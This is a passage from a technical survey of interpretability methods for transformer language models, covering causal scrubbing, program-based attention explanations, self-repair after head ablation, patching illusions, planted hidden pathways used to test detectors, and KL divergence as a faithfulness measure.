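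The researchers tested this on text ending in tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they took the induction heads' outputs from a different text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this increase it avoided:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

One part of the hypothesis says that the induction heads' keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from the token just before. Let $x$ be the real text, $x'$ the other text, $r_S$ the result vector of source token $S$, and $A'$ the previous-token head's attention pattern on $x'$. For the keys, the researchers replaced this head's output at position $D$ with

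$$A'_{D,D-1}\, r_{D-1}(x) + \sum_{S \neq D-1} A'_{D,S}\, r_S(x')$$

and took everything else that feeds the keys from $x'$. The real text could therefore reach the keys only through the previous token. This recovered 79% of the loss, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.171.

Similar claims about the queries and values, that they depend only on the current token's embedding, recovered 51% and 90%. All three together recovered just 35%. The researchers then refined the hypothesis step by step:

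| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, through the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, with predicted attention for three heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

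The last refinement replaces a real attention pattern with a predicted one. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. Their only inputs are token embeddings, so every copy has the same result vector, and the heads' output should be the same if they attend only to the current token. The researchers computed the heads' outputs this way on the real text and took only the error, the difference between the predicted and true outputs, from the other text.

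*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs where the right answer was known, and found that a false hypothesis could score highly when improvements on some inputs cancelled out declines on others. For example, if a model's losses on two inputs are 0.1 and 0.3 and the scrubbed model's are 0.3 and 0.1, the average loss is the same although both predictions have changed. Comparing the two models' outputs on each input would expose the problem. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

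### Programs written by a language model

Researchers have to write each causal scrubbing hypothesis by hand. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write explanations as Python programs instead. Each program receives only the text and returns a complete attention matrix. The procedure had five steps:

1. Record every head's attention matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
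2. Select the largest 2.5% of the attention weights, list them as pairs of tokens, and ask a language model (mainly Claude Sonnet 4) for a program that reproduces the pattern.
3. Score the program by its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real attention, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Show the language model the best and worst cases, ask for one revision, and keep the better version.
4. Pool the programs written for all of a model's heads, and give each head the one that matches it best.
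5. Run the model with the program's matrix in place of the head's own.

The final library had 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and cost about $150 to produce. The programs can be very simple. Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier version of the project, give one that always attends to the next token, one that spreads attention evenly over upcoming punctuation, and one that links words according to the sentence's grammar. (The first two could only suit a model like BERT, whose heads can look ahead.)

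The substitution changes only where a head attends. The head still computes its own result vectors, and the program sets the proportions in which they are mixed. The test therefore evaluates the QK half of an explanation but not the OV half.

### Attention overlap

For step 4, Hayes and colleagues measured the match between the real matrix $A$ and the program's matrix $\hat A$ by intersection over union (IoU):

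$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{D,S}\,\min(\hat A_{D,S},\; A_{D,S})}{\sum_{D,S}\,\max(\hat A_{D,S},\; A_{D,S})}$$

The numerator adds up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of destination $D$ and source $S$, and the denominator adds up the larger.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the program gives all its attention to the first. Taking the smaller of the two weights for each token gives a total of 0.8, and taking the larger gives 1.2, so the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The weights in each row sum to 1, so the IoU is $m/(2-m)$, where $m$ is the average share of attention that the two matrices put in the same place.

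The best program for each head had a mean IoU of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. A head with one of those IoUs shares about 82%, 85% or 88% of its attention with its program, respectively. The programs fit BERT's heads less well, but in every model they did much better than random or uniform attention. The paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%).

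Hayes and colleagues suggest that the scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. The appendix makes this doubtful. Programs written for a particular head matched it with a mean IoU of 46% in GPT-2 but only 28% in TinyLlama, so TinyLlama's heads were harder to explain individually. Its advantage appeared only when each head could take any program in the pool, and TinyLlama's pool had 704 programs to GPT-2's 144. The best of 704 attempts will tend to beat the best of 144. In TinyLlama, 99.9% of heads ended up with a program written for some other head. (The appendix has no such comparison for Llama-3B.)

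### The cost of substitution

Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a 16% rise adds about 0.15 nats of loss per token. Programs with higher IoU did less damage, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly lower accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which are very different from the stories that the programs were derived from.

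These results mean little without a comparison to other replacements. In one comparison, Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into six categories and gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. With 25% of heads replaced, accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks was 40% in GPT-2 and 37% in both TinyLlama and Llama-3B, compared with about 35% for guessing.

The categories were not cleanly separated. Hayes and colleagues had wanted the average patterns of different categories to have an IoU below 0.4, but no model met this condition. Some "wrong" programs may therefore resemble the right ones. That would reduce the matched programs' advantage, so it doesn't explain why they did better.

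The bigger problem is that a wrong attention pattern can do more harm than removing the head. The head then writes a mixture of information it would never normally write, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing the attention patterns of 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Matched programs could beat such replacements merely by not disturbing the model.

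Zero ablation is a better comparison because it shows whether the model needs the heads at all. If deleting a set of heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, the replacement would provide no evidence that the programs capture anything the model uses. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the small accuracy gains in some models after a few replacements may be a pruning effect.

If a program beats deletion, that might be because the head's attention pattern hardly varies between inputs. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention matrices of several pretrained models with constant ones, each the average over many inputs. Replacing half of the matrices caused little or no loss on six tasks, and replacing all of them lowered performance by 8% on average, relative to the same setup with normal attention. The better models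 lost more performance. To show that a program has captured how a head responds to the text, researchers would need to compare the program with the head's average pattern as well as with deletion.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Programs and deletion can be especially hard to tell apart when a head mostly attends to the first token. Many heads in language models do this, even though the first token often has little to do with the prediction. Hayes and colleagues found that first-token programs fitted a substantial share of GPT-2's heads well. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B gave almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt to the marker that opens the text. They argue that this lets a head do almost nothing by default, because the first token's value vector is often close to zero. In a deep model, that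 helps stop information from different tokens blending too much.

When a program replaces a head's attention, the head's output at position $D$ changes by

$$\sum_{S \le D} (\hat A_{D,S} - A_{D,S})\, r_S$$

If the head and the program both put nearly all their weight on a first token whose result vector is close to zero, both outputs are close to zero. Zero ablation then has almost the same effect as substituting the program, so the model's behaviour does not show which is the better account of the head.

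Such inactive heads are common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) could zero more than 12% of heads on average across 14 models, choosing the heads separately for each input, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 1% of normal. For most models, the best way to identify inactive heads was to compare the size of each head's output with that of others in its layer. Checking for attention to the first token missed some of these heads, since a head can also produce very little output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

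The description "attends to the first token" can be true of a head and still omit its function. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the opening marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it attends sharply to the apostrophe. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the opening marker the smallest. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, two of which follow an apostrophe. A program that always attends to the first token would match the head on 98 rows and get an IoU of 98/102, or 96%, despite completely missing the two rows where the head performs its function.

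Some first-token programs may do better than this, because Hayes and colleagues note that they can behave differently on particular tokens. Heads that attend to the first token are not always idle. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing one such head badly damaged coding performance. A first-token program would preserve that head's output, but a constant would preserve it too.

IoU can also be too low. Some heads in the induction study attend to copies of the current token. If one of them divides its attention equally among four copies, a program that attends only to the current token has an IoU of 0.14, but using the program's pattern wouldn't change the head's output because all four result vectors are the same. Comparing the head's outputs under the two patterns would avoid both errors.

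### Replacing the whole computation

Deletion is a weaker baseline when a program has to perform the entire task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They pruned everything that did not affect the output and, where possible, replaced the learned matrices with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position".

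A program counted as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its top prediction matched the original model's at every position the model had been trained to predict. The method often produced short, readable programs for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed on models that did not. All of these models were small and trained on artificial tasks, such as copying sequences or matching brackets, so the results don't show that a language model's heads can be replaced the same way.

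### Rules for attention features

Python programs can reproduce an attention pattern without revealing how the model produces it. Some of Hayes and colleagues' programs could call a grammar parser, for instance, which the model does not have. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived their explanations from the model's weights instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that determine when each output feature is active. They describe three kinds:

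- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one pattern follows another, as when "then" comes after "If".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a distracting token is present. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" in the text draws attention away and weakens it.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

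To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues looked for pairs of input features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token. The pair had to raise the attention score, and the earlier feature had to promote the output feature through the OV circuit. A set of rules predicts that the output feature is active if the text matches any of them.

They scored these predictions by precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predict. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, although the fit was generally worse in later layers. They also found absence rules for more than a quarter of features in the first layer. To check that the distracting tokens in these rules mattered, they added copies of the tokens to the start of texts that activated a feature. The activation fell further with each copy.

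That check changes the model's input, and the main test only predicts activations. Friedman and colleagues never replace a feature with a rule's prediction in the forward pass, so their scores don't measure how much an error would affect the model's output. The rules also predict only whether a feature is active, not how strongly, so two sets of rules with equal precision and recall could degrade the output by very different amounts if substituted into the model. The features come from an autoencoder that reconstructs the head's output imperfectly, so even perfect rules would miss whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

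The choice of test examples makes precision higher than it would be on ordinary text. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 texts with the strongest activations with 100 where the feature was inactive. Suppose a rule catches every real activation but also fires on 5% of inactive cases. Its precision would be about 95% on this balanced sample, but only about 2% on ordinary text if the feature is active at one token in a thousand. Used as a replacement there, the rule would wrongly activate the feature about 50 times for every correct activation.

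## Compensation and unnatural activations after an ablation

Ablating an attention head changes the input to every later component. Some of those components may compensate for the loss, making the head look less important than it is. Others may receive activations that never occur in ordinary use and respond in ways they normally wouldn't, so the measured effect can differ from the head's normal role.

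### A head worth 2 logits

Wang and colleagues observed compensation in their IOI experiments. When they removed the Name Mover Heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name to the output. Researchers now call this self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the correct token, whose total logit is 10. A backup head adds 0.2, and a negative head such as L10H7 subtracts 1. The table shows what might happen when a researcher ablates the first head.

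| Contribution to the logit | Normal run | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Change in normalisation | – | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −2, but the total effect is only −0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

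$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$$

The three sources of repair in this example all occur in real models, and they have different implications for the head's importance.

### Backup heads and released suppression

McDougall and colleagues measured the first two sources in GPT-2 small. They ablated the Name Mover Heads on IOI prompts and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. A head's share of the self-repair is its change divided by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

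The negative heads perform copy suppression, so their repair needs no special mechanism. After the Name Movers are ablated, the model no longer strongly predicts the right name, so the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. This raises the logit difference.

Backup heads respond in the opposite way. They normally attend less to a name when the Name Movers are already copying it. After the ablation they attend to it more, and because they copy what they attend to, they partly replace the missing heads. McDougall and colleagues looked for the signal that normally reduces this attention. They removed the most obvious candidate, the correct name's unembedding direction, from the Name Movers' output. This hardly changed most backup heads, so those heads must be responding to something else in the output, which the researchers did not identify.

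Whether such repair hides a head's importance depends on the mechanism. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy circuits in which one component normally outputs $u$ and a second component responds to it. In the erasure circuit, the second component always subtracts whatever the first one wrote, so the final output is zero with or without the ablation. In the self-repair circuit, the second component outputs nothing unless the first is ablated, in which case it outputs $u$ itself. Ablating the first component therefore has no total effect in either circuit. This result is accurate for the erasure circuit, where the first component never had any net influence, but misleading for the self-repair circuit, where it was producing the entire output.

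The head in the table is a mixture of the two. The negative head was already cancelling 0.5 of that head's 2 logits in the normal run, so 1.5 is a reasonable estimate of that head's net contribution. The backup head adds its extra 0.7 only because of the ablation.

### Compensation between layers

McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour in larger models the Hydra effect, and it involves both mechanisms. In their Chinchilla model, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers' contributions barely changed. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

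Much of the response came from MLPs. Late MLPs in this model tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that had been promoting the token was ablated. The compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the fit accounted for 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation at that depth came from MLPs lowering the logit less, which resembles the erasure circuit more than a backup.

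Later layers in newer models also partly cancel earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Varying the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly linearly. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared during pretraining.

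GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so experiments on GPT-2 may understate how much of a layer's output disappears one layer later. However, Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layers, so their results don't give the size of the correction for any one head. A vector can also lose part of its length without losing the part that matters for a given token.

### Repair by normalisation

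The third source of repair is the final normalization step, which doesn't depend on any head or neuron responding to the ablation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual vector by a scale factor proportional to the vector's length. (GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, and many newer models use a close relative, RMSNorm.) A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The remaining contributions are then divided by a smaller factor, and the logits rise.

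For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation. The first term can be large because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then 0.2 − 0.204, or −0.004. A 2% change in scale has hidden almost the entire effect.

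Across many layers and models, normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the ratio is unstable, and they had to clip it to between 0% and 100% for each token.

The figure also depends on tracking a single logit. Suppose a competing token in the example has a logit of 9 that the head doesn't affect. The change in scale raises it to 9.18, so the logit difference between the two tokens falls from 1 to 0.816, compared with 0.8 if the scale hadn't changed. Normalisation has repaired 98% of the loss in the right token's logit but only 8% of the loss in the logit difference. This kind of repair should therefore be much smaller in studies that score ablations by logit difference when the competing logits are close.

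The replacement value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The scale factor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

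### How regular is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda found that later components restore a varying share of an ablated head's effect, so researchers can't correct for this self-repair with a fixed factor. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. In Pythia-1B alone, they tested every head on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

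The neurons responsible also vary from token to token. On any one token, a few neurons in the final MLP layer often did much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

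Nobody has established why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing activations, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines a prediction of the next token. If one head fails to perform a function, the signal that triggers that function remains in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability responds to it. This would explain backup heads well, but it fits less well with their informal observation that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired.

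Self-repair is a limited problem when searching for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head can lose half its measured effect and still stand out. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

### What a direct-effect measurement misses

A direct-effect measurement avoids self-repair because it holds later components fixed, so backup heads cannot contribute more and negative heads cannot suppress less. The researcher must also freeze the normalisation factor, or the self-repair caused by changes in it will remain. McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% score for copy suppression compares two ablations of L10H7's direct effect, so compensation by L11H10 cannot have inflated it.

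However, the measurement ignores a head's effects through other components, so the S-Inhibition Heads would look unimportant on IOI. So would a head at an earlier token position, which can affect the final prediction only through later attention. In McGrath and colleagues' model, ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

It can also overestimate a head's contribution. In the example at the start of this section, it gives the full 2 logits, including the 0.5 that the negative head cancels in every normal run. Such overestimates may be common in the models where neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's effects.

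For heads with indirect effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching, which changes only chosen paths through the model and so can leave the backup heads at their normal values. This works if the researcher already knows which paths matter. If the question is whether the model can still do the task without the head, the researcher doesn't need to correct for compensation, because it is part of the answer.

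### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to self-repair. They became more cautious because the repair caused by normalisation is a by-product of how an ablation changes the length of a vector. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the model into a state that no input could produce.

An unnatural state can also make a false explanation look right. The clearest examples come from patching experiments, where researchers insert activations from a second prompt and check whether the model gives the answer that suits that prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation $h$ along only one direction $v$, of length 1:

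$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $h'$ is the activation on the second prompt. If the model then responds as it would to the second prompt, we might naturally conclude that $v$ represents whatever differs between the two prompts.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first isn't connected to it and the second is always zero. The first unit still varies with the input.

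Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that leaves out the third unit. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), which projects onto $v$ as (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right output for an input of 5, although the third unit, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The output changes because projecting onto $v$ turns part of the difference in the disconnected first unit into activation of the dormant second unit.

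They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on IOI. The S-Inhibition Heads pass the Name Movers a signal for whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They tried two locations after layer 8's attention heads: the hidden activations of that layer's MLP and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. The scores below are the average fall in the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value, on prompts with new names and templates.

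| What the patch replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on this disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the entire MLP activation did not help at all. For the residual-stream direction, the researchers removed the part that has no effect on the Name Movers' queries. That direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues could even find a stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

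Alternatively, the MLP might contain two real copies of the signal that cancel out, so patching one would have an effect and patching both would not. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. By their argument, a similar direction should exist in every MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and it would be strange for all of these MLPs to compute the signal twice and cancel it.

### The dispute over the illusion

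Makelov and colleagues called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part.

To show this, they return to the three-unit network and apply Makelov and colleagues' check to (0, 0, 1), the direction of the unit that really carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 then moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

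That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.894, 0.447), the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both leftover parts lie along it. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, but the example doesn't show that it rejects good ones in a real model. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

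Wu and colleagues' criticism of the IOI evidence is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. IOI is not such an extreme case, though, because its average logit difference is about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall would be roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the signal, so one of them could matter even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

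The two teams agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. Patching the residual stream changed 70% of answers, and patching the MLP changed 4%. Neither team believes that GPT-2 small normally represents the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP. They disagree about whether a patch that moves the logits anyway is an illusion or a discovery about what the network can do.

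### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that whether unnatural activations matter depends on the claim being made. They found that three common methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two classes, all produce activations outside the model's natural distribution. They call a departure harmless if later computation ignores it, for example because the next weights map the change to zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

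One of their examples has three units and a score equal to the sum of their activations. A positive score means class A. Each class has two typical inputs, and the intervention adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
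| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs are now classified as A. The first gets this result through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs, while the second gets it through unit 1, as a natural A input might. We can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone.

Using unit 3 is a problem for the claim that the model normally recognises class A this way, but not for the narrower claim that adding this vector changes the classification. An intervention that looks safe in one context can also change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures in one DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty during training, without losing accuracy. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general way to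 tell harmless cases from pernicious ones.

### Planted pathways

To test whether such cases can be detected, researchers need to know which interventions work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made sure they would know by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer, but only above a threshold that none of the benchmark prompts reaches. The models therefore answer those prompts exactly as before, and a unit can become active only when an intervention pushes the later layer beyond its usual range.

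Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on.

Measuring how far the altered activation lies from natural ones did not reliably catch these cases in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard distance measures never exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal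 route often takes a larger one.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers after the intervention. It works as follows:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron in normal runs that give the same answer as the altered run.
2. Repeat the intervention, forcing every neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears, relative to the model's typical preference on natural prompts.

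Suppose an intervention gives the new answer a lead of 4 logits, but the old answer leads by 1 when the neurons are confined to their ranges. The lead has changed by 5 logits, so if a typical lead is 4 logits, the score is 5/4, or 1.25. A score above 1 means that unusual neuron activity contributed more than a typical lead.

The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. These high scores are partly by design, because confining the neurons to that range has nearly the same effect as switching off some of the pathways. In a harder version, Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of neurons raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most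 of these settings, but not for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, where it stayed near chance.

Trained directions were particularly likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Training rewards any direction that produces the intended answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

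### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied their test to the four models without planted units and added IOI as a third task. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, they also trained DAS with its most obvious directions forbidden, to encourage it to find another route. When they excluded both the single largest direction of variation and the direction ordinary DAS had found, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes scored above 1. The real signal probably spans more directions than they excluded.

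Qwen2.5-7B was the exception: about 30% of this restricted DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1, all at the final token. Liu and Chen call these candidates because later layers may compensate when the test confines a neuron, and such self-repair can distort the score.

The low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia are good evidence against hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range. In models with such pathways planted, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes. It caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which every neuron stayed within its range, so these could be common in unmodified models without being detected. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position, which leaves out pathways through attention.

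### From patching to ablation

The self-repair results come from ablating heads and layers, so they apply directly to head ablations. The work on misleading directions and hidden pathways concerns patching, often along trained directions, and only part of it applies to them.

The illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP is unlikely for a head's output, because it requires directions that vary with the input but don't affect anything later in the model. An MLP has thousands of these directions because its output matrix discards most of its hidden dimensions. A head's output matrix maps 64 numbers to 768, which normally discards nothing. Resample ablation of a whole head is even safer because it inserts a real output of the head, although spoofing is still possible.

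An ordinary ablation also doesn't search for a direction that gives the intended result. Liu and Chen found no sign of unusual neuron activity in any successful patch that replaced the whole residual vector at one position. That is reassuring for resample ablation, but they did not test removing single heads, and zero ablation can move the residual stream further from its natural values.

The risk is greater for preserving ablations, where success means the model keeps working, because a hidden pathway could make a poor explanation pass. CSPA avoids this because it changes only L10H7's direct path to the logits, so no later MLP receives the altered output. Ahmad and colleagues' masks don't avoid it, because every later layer responds to them, and training them is much closer to DAS than to deleting a head. Li and Janson's optimal ablation is between DAS and deleting a head, since it also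 involves training but can use only a constant.

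## KL divergence and the other measures of faithfulness

The result of an ablation experiment can depend heavily on how researchers measure the change in the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues scored the same copy suppression experiment in three ways and found that their explanation accounted for 77%, 82% or 45% of L10H7's effect.

### Change and damage

KL divergence measures how much an ablation changes the model's predictions, regardless of whether they get better or worse. To find out whether they got worse, researchers can use the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

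In the earlier three-token example, an ablation changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The KL divergence is 0.085 nats whichever token comes next, but the change in loss depends on the token:

| Correct token | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.69 | +0.34 |
| Second | 1.61 | 1.20 | −0.41 |
| Third | 2.30 | 1.61 | −0.69 |

If the third token is correct, the ablation improves the prediction and lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is still positive.

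The two measures are closely related. If $\rho_i$ is the true probability that token $i$ comes next in this context, the average change in loss is

$$\sum_i \rho_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Replacing $\rho_i$ with the clean model's probability $p_i$ gives the KL divergence, which is therefore the average rise in loss that an ablation would cause if the clean model's probabilities were exactly right. If the ablated model's probabilities were right instead, the ablation would lower the loss in the example by 0.092 nats on average.

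Real models are not exactly right, and many of their heads do harm on particular tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that almost all heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small did harm on some completions, and most had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, did harm on the majority of completions, although their average effect was beneficial. KL divergence counts harmful and helpful effects alike, which suits a study of what a head does. It is the wrong measure for deciding whether the model would be better off without the head.

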